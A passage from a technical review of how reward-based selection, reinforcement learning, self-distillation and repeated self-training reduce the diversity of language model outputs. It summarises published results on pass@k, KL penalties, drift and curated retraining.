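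Their remedy subtracts a multiple γ of the log-probability from the reward of each correct response. This raises the original probabilities of correct responses to the power 1 − γ/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With γ at half of β, A would be about four times as common as E. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@k in their experiments, by up to 6.7% on the AIME 2024 competition. This is evidence that the remedy works, but any method that flattens the distribution could help, regardless of what narrowed it.

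### Small steps favour common approaches

A different argument does show sharpening, even with unlimited samples. Suppose again that each approach has one adjustable logit. Plain policy-gradient training, on average, changes the logit of approach i at a rate proportional to

m(i) · (v(i) − p),

where m(i) is its current probability, v(i) is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and p is the current pass rate. For a passing approach this is m(i) · (1 − p). A's logit therefore starts by rising 17 times as fast as E's. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so that ratio grows.

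The path has an exact solution when the steps are very small. If θ is the logit of a passing approach, e^(−θ) falls at the same rate for all of them. Starting from the original model, this gives:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 99% pass | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 99.9% pass | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
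| Filtered target | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Four approaches pass every time, but training drifts towards the one that was most common at the start. The reward does not correct this drift, because any mix of approaches that always pass earns the same reward.

Offline fine-tuning on filtered samples instead changes each logit, on average, in proportion to q\*(i) − m(i), where q\* is the filtered target. If A becomes more common than it is in the target, its logit falls, and the average update is zero once the model matches the target. Real models share weights between approaches, so the table indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

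Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, model multi-step reasoning as a walk through a tree in which some correct routes include an unlikely step. They prove that, without a KL penalty, the probability of every such route eventually falls below any chosen threshold under REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO or an online form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The proof uses exact average gradients, so drawing more samples would not prevent this decline.

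Rare routes have a second disadvantage in Bu and colleagues' model because they solve fewer versions of a problem and so earn less reward on average. A pass/fail filter likewise favours approaches that succeed more reliably. The trained model almost always fails versions that only a rare route can solve. Bu and colleagues prove that a KL penalty, or rejecting easy problems, helps preserve the rare routes.

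The number of updates in the theorem's proof grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, so the theorem describes where training ends up, possibly after a very long time. Its formula for online rejection-sampling fine-tuning differentiates through the sampling step, whereas developers normally treat the kept responses as fixed. With fixed responses, the average update at each step is the same as in REINFORCE, and the theorem covers REINFORCE too. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

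#### Losses that spread to unsolved problems

Reduced diversity on one problem can spread to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many training problems a model had solved at least once during GRPO training, and compared this with how many the original model solved with the same number of samples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on two sets of mathematics problems.

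The model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems faster at first but eventually fell behind the original model. It also gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems than the original did. GRPO's reward term contributes nothing on a problem where every answer is wrong, so if each problem had its own weights, the model would keep guessing there as it did originally and could not fall behind. Concentrating on the right answer to one problem seems to make a model give fewer distinct answers to others.

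All of a model's answers to an unsolved problem are wrong, so having fewer distinct ones matters only because the correct answer may be among those the model has stopped trying.

### A target that the model cannot match

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to the exponential tilt. For pass/fail rewards, this tilt approaches the filtered target as β approaches zero. A perfectly flexible model with a perfect optimiser would therefore keep its variety, but Dymetman explains why a real model might not.

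The objective prefers model 1 to model 2 when

(pass rate of 1 − pass rate of 2) − β · (divergence of 1 − divergence of 2) > 0,

where each divergence is the KL from that model to the original. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, the first model nearly reproduces the filtered target but fails 7% of the time. The second fails only 2% of the time and puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The second is 0.78 nats further from the original, so the objective prefers it whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

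Selecting by reward can reduce diversity when the model cannot represent the filtered target. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct response, because it only has to make each successive token likely. To reproduce the whole filtered target, it must adjust the probabilities at every point where responses branch, which a given model cannot do for some targets.

Dymetman tests this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 do. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot enforce the rule in general. The model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β is 0.2, and on 000 alone when β is 0.1. Entropy falls from about 3.1 nats to 0.04 at the smallest β, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered target.

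The same limited model can get much closer to the target by minimising forward KL, but it then passes only about 39% of the time, barely more than the original 35%. A model that cannot match the target falls short on variety when it minimises reverse KL and on accuracy when it minimises forward KL.

Dymetman also trained a model that could represent the filtered target exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small, so the limited model explains only part of the collapse. Starting from a solution trained with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse. This fits the logit example above, where early updates favour common approaches long before training reaches the target.

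#### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested how the choice of divergence affects training on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Their method, α-DPG, keeps the filtered target fixed and changes only the divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model and the target. It uses forward KL at α = 0 and approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. The last column shows the entropy of the lemmas that the proofs use.

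| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

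The original model overtook the GRPO-trained model once each had 16 attempts per problem. Moving from forward KL towards reverse KL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 and the variety of lemmas. Every α-DPG run used the same target distribution, so the choice of divergence must have caused much of this difference.

It is less clear that one divergence gives a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than another. Forward KL preserved variety but improved pass@1 much less, and GRPO with a strong KL penalty came close to the same result. Among models with a pass@1 of about 70%, those trained with α between 0.96 and 0.99 had a pass@256 of 81.5% to 86.0%, while those trained with the reinforcement-learning methods GRPO, RLOO and ReMax had 81.0% to 84.5%. Each problem is worth half a percentage point, so the two groups differ by only a few problems. Choosing α seems to be largely a matter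 of deciding how much variety to give up for accuracy.

Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergences lead to different best solutions or only to different paths through training. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the model then kept more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the difference would be at least partly due to the training path.

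### Training after accuracy stops improving

Diversity can keep falling after accuracy levels off. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The model attempted each problem eight times per epoch and was trained without a KL penalty.

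Averaged over two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The success rate on the training problems kept rising over those epochs, from 69% to 77%, so the model was becoming more reliable on problems it had already practised. By the end, it solved 64% of them in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

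Chen and colleagues explain this through the value of further practice. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and raising p slightly increases it at the rate

k · (1 − p)^(k−1).

Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight (p = 1/8), pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, and its derivative with respect to p is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's responses less diverse.

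To test this, they updated the model only on problems it had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems it had never solved raised pass@256 above the original model's on both harder tests. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline tended to grow with the number of successes. Every attempt at the unsolved problems is wrong, so training on them can only make wrong responses less likely. This suggests that the decline in pass@256 comes more from reinforcing correct responses than from suppressing wrong ones, although the two groups of problems also differ in difficulty.

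A model that fails a problem in all eight attempts may still be able to solve it. With a 1% success rate per attempt, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is also 92%. The zero-success group therefore includes many problems that the model could already solve given enough attempts.

Stopping early recovered part of the loss. Chen and colleagues tried this with a variant of REINFORCE that gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones:

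| | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.4 | 80.9 | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| After 5 epochs | 36.0 | 79.4 | 36.3 | 77.4 |
| After 10 epochs | 37.6 | 78.3 | 37.3 | 74.9 |
| After 20 epochs | 38.9 | 77.9 | 38.5 | 73.7 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first five epochs, and on OlympiadBench most of the decline in pass@256 came later. These results come from one training run per method, on one model and one training set.

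### The dispute over pass@k and ability

Yue and colleagues interpret the decline at large k as evidence that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reasoning ability beyond its base model's. Chen and colleagues reply that an average can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if its losses on other problems are larger.

Across three tests, the original model failed 265 of 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could solve.

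Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem may produce one correct response in one test and none in the next. If a problem's success rate had not changed and the two tests together produced five correct responses, the chance that all five came from the original model would be only about 3%, and the chance that all five came from the trained model would be the same. The original model produced at least five correct responses for 32 of the 152 lost problems, while the trained model did so for only three of the 38 gained problems. The evidence for losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for gains.

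It is also hard to tell whether a gain represents a new ability, because training might only make a rare solution common enough to appear. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Kruszewski and colleagues, like Yue, describe reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviour already present in the base model. Both sides could agree on the measurements but disagree about whether making a one-in-500 solution reliable counts as a new ability.

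A separate objection is that guessing inflates pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues along these lines that a measure of reasoning should check the steps as well as the answer. Guessing cannot explain the decline on Lean problems, though, because Lean checks the whole proof.

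Chen and colleagues cite another reply by Yu (2025), who regards pass@k as a way to diagnose how well a model explores rather than as a training objective. That use seems reasonable. A fall in pass@256 shows that some solutions have become too rare to find in 256 attempts. This matters much more to a developer who plans to sample many responses and check them than to one who will show users a single answer.

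### Self-distillation from a correct answer

Some methods, such as SDFT, train a model to match a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that this can reduce the diversity of the target distribution itself.

The copy, or teacher, sees a correct response d, usually one of the model's own, and judges new responses by how likely they are given d. In their analysis, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

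q(y) ∝ m₀(y) · exp(average of log [m₀(y | d) / m₀(y)] / (1 + β)),

where m₀ is the original model and the average is over the correct responses the teacher might see. The term inside the average is large when seeing d makes y more likely. Responses that resemble common demonstrations therefore gain more than equally correct responses that do not. A pass/fail reward has no such preference, so its best possible model keeps their original ratio.

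In the running example, suppose that seeing a demonstration multiplies the teacher's probability of using the same approach by four, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If demonstrations come from the filtered target, A is the demonstration 59% of the time and E 4%. With β = 0, A becomes about 36 times as common as E, up from 17 times. With β = 1, it becomes about 24 times as common, and a stronger penalty reduces the effect without ever removing it.

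The researchers compared this method with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, averaging over four subjects:

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation had higher accuracy than GRPO on the first attempt but gained much less from further attempts. Because the questions are multiple choice, some of GRPO's advantage at pass@16 could come from guessing. One exception was Olmo, which did better with self-distillation on both measures in materials science.

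A path-finding task gives clearer evidence. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find routes through graphs in which each route passed through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. Some routes were shorter and easier than others. The self-distilled models did well on ordinary graphs but used the fewest categories. They failed completely when the researchers broke some routes, so that a model needed to have learned the alternatives.

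The researchers took correct routes from other models with different levels of variety and used them as demonstrations. Even with the more varied demonstrations, the self-distilled models used few categories, so unequal demonstrations cannot be the only cause. The method also minimises reverse KL and trains the model on its own samples, so the causes described above may add to the effect.

The results also show that token entropy can be a misleading measure of diversity, because a model can vary its wording while using the same approach every time. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from repeated attempts. None of this applies to Apple's simple self-distillation, where the model never sees a correct answer and where pass@5 rose.

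### Too few responses per prompt

Offline fine-tuning can also reduce diversity because the responses kept for a prompt may represent very little of the filtered target. In the running example, four random passing responses have an average entropy of 0.65 nats, compared with 1.00 for the full target. A model trained long enough to fit each prompt's data exactly would lose an average of 0.35 nats of entropy in this example.

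Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe how fine-tuning reduces diversity at a single token. Each update makes the token in the training text more likely and every alternative less likely, including alternatives that would have been just as good. If the training text is "I like coffee", for example, the update makes "tea" less likely after "I like".

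If the same example keeps appearing, the updates continue until its token has all the probability, unless similar prompts supply the alternatives.

Li and colleagues propose a method called GEM. In its simplest form, it takes probability only from the model's most likely token, and stops once the token in the training text becomes the most likely. When Llama-3.1-8B could make repeated attempts, GEM beat ordinary fine-tuning by five points on chat and eight on code generation. It often matched ordinary fine-tuning with half as many samples.

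In theory, GEM minimises reverse KL with an entropy bonus. This is compatible with the Lean results, where forward KL preserved the most variety, because the targets differ. Kruszewski and colleagues' forward-KL method keeps drawing new samples and reweights them to represent the full filtered target, whereas Li and colleagues consider a limited set of examples. Forward KL preserves the variety in its training data, so it has none to preserve when there is only one response.

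Li and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning without selecting responses by reward, but their argument also applies to reward-selected data. It applies more strongly when a developer keeps only the top response for each prompt.

### Where diversity fell and where it held

In online training, the loss of diversity depended partly on the difficulty of the test. Chen and colleagues measured pass@256 on four mathematics tests after 20 epochs of REINFORCE. They also tested their own method, Bayesian boundary gating, which gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved and ignores those it solves in at least four of eight attempts.

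| Test | Original | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

REINFORCE lost most on the two tests of intermediate difficulty. These contain many problems that the original model solves only occasionally, and a small fall in probability can leave such problems unsolved in every attempt. MATH-500 has fewer of them because the original model solves most of its problems often. On AIME, the largest losses may appear only with more attempts, and Yue and colleagues found a decline there at k = 1,024. AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain from boundary gating amounts to three problems.

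Boundary gating matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four tests but reduced first-attempt accuracy. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. With the REINFORCE variant from the early-stopping experiment, leaving out problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.2% and lowered pass@1 by only 0.6 points.

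A KL penalty preserved diversity in some experiments. In the Lean tests, GRPO with a strong penalty left only three previously solvable problems unsolved. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO kept both groups at every non-zero penalty they tried, while self-distillation kept only one at every penalty. But Song and colleagues' training objective also included a KL penalty, and their models' responses still became less diverse. The penalty has to be strong enough to offset the tendency of training to favour common responses, and the Lean results suggest that a penalty that strong also removes much of the improvement in pass@1.

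Offline fine-tuning on filtered responses should preserve variety if the developer keeps many responses per prompt, the filter accepts different approaches equally often, and training stops before the model memorises its examples. The experiments in this section do not test that prediction directly, because the online studies did not train an offline model on the same filtered samples. Offline training can make a model's responses less varied when the filter favours one kind of response. For example, Islam and colleagues' tool-using model made far fewer tool calls after training on conversations that had passed a quality filter, most of which were short.

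## What happens when selection and training are repeated?

Developers often repeat the cycle by sampling new responses from the fine-tuned model, applying the same selection rule, and training on the responses it keeps. If the rule favors certain kinds of responses, each new round applies that preference to a model already trained on responses the rule favored. Chance differences in which responses were sampled also carry over, because each round samples from a model trained on what the previous round kept.

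### How a tilt compounds

Suppose that the model learns its target exactly in every round. Best-of-n raises F, the probability that a response scores no higher than some level, to the power n. The next round starts from F^n and produces (F^n)^n, so after T rounds the result is

F^(n^T),

which is the target of a single round of best-of-n^T. Three rounds at n = 4 therefore equal one round of best-of-64, which in the running example leaves almost nothing but D.

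Repeating selection and training gives strong selection with fewer samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 samples for each prompt, compared with 64 for the equivalent single round. Sessa and colleagues used this in an iterative version of BOND, which repeatedly trains the model towards best-of-2 of a recent copy of itself. Ten rounds would equal best-of-1,024 if the model matched the best-of-2 distribution exactly each time.

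The same property makes it easy to select too strongly without noticing. In the earlier example of a reward model that slightly overrates a rare bad response, repeated best-of-4 selection would raise true quality in the first round but lower it below its starting point by the third. A developer who measured quality only after the first round would see a clear improvement and might well continue.

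An exponential tilt also compounds, since T rounds with strength β equal one round with strength β/T. A pass/fail filter doesn't compound, because every response passes after one exact round and the filter has nothing left to remove. The correct approaches therefore keep the same proportions however many times the developer repeats the filter.

This holds only if the check gives the same result for the same response each time. If it accepts response y with probability a(y), then T rounds multiply the response's original probability by a(y)^T. Suppose again that the check rejects half of the correct responses that use approach D, this time at random. D's share of the kept responses is 4.3% after one round and 0.3% after five. Repeated rounds can also reduce the effect of random errors. When a tenth of the candidates were correct, the earlier check with 5% errors in each direction produced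 data that was 68% correct. A second round would raise that to 98%. If the check instead accepts the same wrong responses every time, as a fixed set of unit tests would, the data stays 68% correct.

When learning is imperfect, a pass/fail filter can also shift the model toward approaches that pass more often, round after round. In the earlier case, A passes 90% of the time and D 30%. If training changes how often the model chooses each approach but not how reliably it carries it out, the ratio of A to D triples every round, rising from about 7 to 193 after three rounds.

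### Drift from small samples

Real rounds use a limited number of responses. In the simplest model of this, the next model reproduces the exact proportions among k kept responses. Variety here means one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two responses use different approaches. If the refitted model produces two responses, there is a 1/k chance that both copy the same kept response. Otherwise they copy two independent draws from the previous model. Therefore

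expected variety after a round = (1 − 1/k) × variety before it.

This loss happens even if the developer keeps responses at random. The table shows how much of the original variety remains on average:

| Responses kept | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% |
| k = 16 | 94% | 82% | 72% | 52% |
| k = 64 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 85% |

The same mathematics describes genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that the average share of each form stays constant, even though individual forms disappear. Averaged over many runs, E would still make up 3% of responses. In a single run, an approach missing from the kept responses is lost permanently, and eventually only one approach remains, which is A in half of all runs and E in 3%.

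Repeating the whole process with different random seeds can help distinguish drift from a tilt, because drift makes different runs lose different approaches, while a tilt moves all runs in the same direction.

The relevant k can be larger than the number of responses per prompt. If a model handles 1,000 similar prompts in the same way, one response to each gives a k of about 1,000, and five rounds remove only 0.5% of the variety. Keeping some old data also preserves variety. In Riis's model, replacing only a fraction α of the data each round reduces the loss per round from 1/k to α²/k. With k = 4, replacing half the data leaves 72% of the variety after five rounds, compared with 24% when all of it is replaced.

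#### Adding samples from the original distribution

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, calculates what happens if each round also includes m fresh samples from a fixed source, such as real data. Variety then settles at this fraction of the source's variety:

m(2k + m − 1) / (k + 2km + m²).

When k is much larger than m, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which doesn't depend on k. One fresh sample per round then preserves about two-thirds of the variety, and ten preserve about 95%. This share rises gradually with m, so there is no threshold above which the process becomes safe.

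The developer needs more samples to find rare approaches than these averages suggest. The developer would need about 33 new samples per round to have a 63% chance of including E. The same chance of including an approach that occurs once in 10,000 responses would require 10,000 new samples per round.

Gilestro also tested how closely trained networks follow this formula. Small sequence-generating networks lost variety more slowly than predicted because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data. An image generator lost it faster because it favoured its most common outputs. It went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds, but kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real. The formula can therefore serve as a reference point for language models, but not as a forecast of how fast they will lose variety.

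### The theory of retraining on selected outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied repeated selection by people who usually, but not always, choose the best candidate. A user sees n candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model trains on the chosen responses. The researchers assumed that it learns their distribution perfectly and that rewards have an upper limit, r_max. They proved that

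average of e^r after a round ≥ average before + [(n − 1)/n] · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max).

The average reward keeps rising as long as reward varies between responses. In the long run, the average reaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. With very large n, each round is an exponential tilt with β = 1, so ten rounds have the same effect as a single tilt with β = 0.1. In the running example, D made up half of the responses after that tilt.

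Responses can still differ after the variance in their reward vanishes. If the original model has some chance of producing a response with the maximum reward, the process converges to that model's distribution restricted to maximum-reward responses. The number of approaches that tie for the highest reward therefore determines how narrow the long-run result is. With pass/fail rewards, the result is the filtered target, which keeps all four correct approaches. Only D remains under the reward model's scores, because it alone has the maximum.

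The researchers illustrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't tied to a particular class, but the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

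#### What original data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also considered training each round on a mixture, with a share s of selected responses and 1 − s of original data. No approach can then fall below 1 − s times its original share, because the original data alone supplies that much. If s is below 1/n, they also prove that the KL divergence from the model to the original distribution never exceeds

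log [(1 − s) / (1 − sn)].

With n = 4, this limit is 0.41 nats when 10% of the data is selected and 1.39 nats when 20% is selected. Average reward still ends higher than it started. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly balanced while reward rose and then levelled off.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger shares of selected data, but responses can still stay varied. Suppose a developer repeats best-of-4 in the running example and adds an equal amount of data from the original model each round. The mix settles at about 51% D, 26% A, 14% B, 8% C and 2% E. Its entropy is 1.24 nats, almost the same as the original model's. However, C, which is wrong, remains because nobody filtered the original model's samples. Running the pass/fail check on them too would remove it.

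### Hostile and competing preferences

Some of the people choosing responses may not want the model to improve. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse a case where a fraction φ of them follow a hostile reward h instead of the true reward r. For large candidate pools, their update rule changes the average of e^r by

(1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / average of e^r + φ · Cov(e^r, e^h) / average of e^h.

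The first term is never negative. The second is negative when the hostile choosers tend to prefer responses with low true reward, and the average falls if this term outweighs the first. The same formula applies to a reward model that sometimes scores responses by a misleading feature. These errors do little damage if good responses tend to have that feature.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred some classes to others. When an attacker chose which 20% of the preference labels to reverse, the model ended up generating mostly the least popular classes. Reversing 20% at random did less damage, though the results varied between runs. Real data pulled the model back towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users wanted, because it contains no information about what users prefer. The theory again assumes that training finds the best possible fit in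 every round.

People can also disagree without any of them being hostile. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, suppose that each selection uses reward r₁ with probability w and reward r₂ otherwise. For large pools,

new probability = old probability × [w · e^(r₁) / Z₁ + (1 − w) · e^(r₂) / Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). They prove that under certain conditions the model keeps two groups of responses, one for each preference. As the two preferences become more distinct, the first group's share approaches w. Its original share makes no difference as long as it wasn't zero. An approach that the model rarely used could therefore end up in half of its responses if half of the selections favoured it.

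The proof requires the two groups to be separate and each to score poorly on the other's reward. It also requires every other response to lose probability in every round, which rules out a compromise that scores well on both rewards. Near the predicted limit, a compromise that scores d below the maximum on both rewards has its probability multiplied by about 2e^(−d) each round, so it would spread if d were below 0.69. The researchers saw something similar in a simulation, where the model moved to a point between the two preferred outcomes when they were close together.

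In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the entropy of the classes was 0.03 nats with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences and 1.69 with five, out of a maximum of 2.30. When the weights were unequal, entropy was lower than the theory suggests. With w = 0.3, a split in proportion to the weights would have an entropy of 0.61 nats, but the measured value was only 0.04. A minority preference can apparently disappear in practice even when the theoretical limit would preserve it.

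### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran an early test of repeated training on language models. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on reference solutions. In each later round, they sampled 50 responses per problem from the latest model and trained it on the correct ones, on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or on the two kinds of data in alternate rounds. The tasks covered commonsense questions, mathematics and programming.

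Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. Llama-2-7B, trained only on correct responses, improved from 41.6% to 53.9% on grade-school mathematics. In a closer study of Mistral-7B, however, responses became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations used under all three methods. The researchers used the term "self-improvement reversal" for higher accuracy combined with weaker underlying abilities.

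Two further tests supported their interpretation. They gave the first fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at the problems that only later models had solved on the first try, and it solved nearly all of them. They also trained models on grade-school problems and tested them on harder algebra. Repeated training on correct responses reduced algebra accuracy, while training on pairs increased it, but mostly on the easier problems.

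The sampler settings could reduce variety in this way, though an exact pass/fail filter shouldn't. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75 with a top-p of 0.95. If each model learned its training distribution exactly, the effective temperature would be multiplied by 0.75 every round and would reach 0.32 after four rounds, even without top-p truncation. Truncation would also remove more unlikely tokens each round. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and imperfect learning could also have contributed. A comparison with samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation would help separate the causes.

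Later work has found similar plateaus. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a shopping assistant was trained repeatedly on its own top-rated conversations. The first round increased the number of these conversations by 55% for fashion and 43% for furniture. Later gains were smaller, and the researchers stopped after five rounds because the sixth made the model worse. *ImProver 2* (2026), on rewriting formal proofs, reports that most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. It attributes this to the model having learned the most common and useful rewrites by then.

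### Training several models separately

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve variety by training a group of models. Three copies of a model answered each question, then revised their answers after reading summaries of the others' responses. The method treated the final majority answer as correct, so it needed no answer key. The researchers then trained each answering model only on its own first responses that matched the majority, and trained separate "critic" models to revise answers.

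On competition mathematics problems, the group of models based on Phi-3 improved from 58.8% accuracy after one round to 66.0% after five, and the group based on Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers trained a single model in a similar way, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell. Its responses also became much more alike, while the group's remained varied.

Drift is one reason to expect separately trained models to preserve variety as a group. Three models that start out identical but never share training data may each eventually settle on a single approach, though not necessarily the same one. If the developer picks a model at random for each response, two responses come from different models two-thirds of the time. The group therefore keeps at least two-thirds of the original variety on average, however many rounds it trains for.

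This argument depends on the models having separate training data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that models become more alike when they train on one another's outputs. In Subramaniam and colleagues' method, the models discuss their answers, but each learns to produce only its own. However, the developer has to train and run several models, which took four high-end graphics processors in these experiments. Giving a single user-facing model the group's variety would also require a further training step.

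### A strict check over several rounds

Gains can continue for longer when the check is strict and the model starts from a low success rate. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. A game passed the check if it started without errors. In each round, the latest model made eight attempts at each of 111 training tasks. The researchers combined the games that passed with 111 reference games and retrained the original model on the combined set. They tested the trained models on 25 tasks from types of game that were not in the training data.

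| Training data | Attempts that start | Tasks solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference games only | 8.8% | 84% |
| Strict check, round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Strict check, round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Strict check, round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Lenient check, round 1 | 8.6% | 84% |
| Duplicated reference games | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient check accepted 887 of the first model's 888 attempts, but only 73 of them passed the strict check. Training on the same number of games chosen by the lenient check removed the whole first-round gain. Duplicating reference games made the model worse, so the strict check's advantage did not come from having more data.

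The check measured whether a game started without errors, which is a low standard. According to an AI judge that played no part in training, the share of attempts that started and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The improvement therefore extended beyond what the check measured, but most of the games that started still did not follow the description.

#### What wrong examples cost

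Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of precision more directly, using programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own solutions and varied only the share that passed every test. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions passed, 5.4 points when 75% did, 3.6 when 50% did and 1.9 when 25% did, so the gain was almost proportional to precision.

Rejecting correct solutions did far less harm than accepting wrong ones. Hiding three-quarters of the correct candidates for each problem made no measurable difference when the researchers kept the number of training examples the same. Making a quarter of the examples wrong lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This supports using a strict check and sampling more candidates to replace those it rejects. Sampling four times as many candidates improved accuracy by 1.6 points with a strict check, but had no clear effect with a check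 that accepted partly correct solutions.

This result applies to fine-tuning on kept responses, where rejected responses go unused. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to avoid rejected responses, including correct ones. When the researchers hid a quarter of the correct verdicts during GRPO training, the model's success rate on its own training attempts fell from 70% to 61%.

#### Why these gains continued

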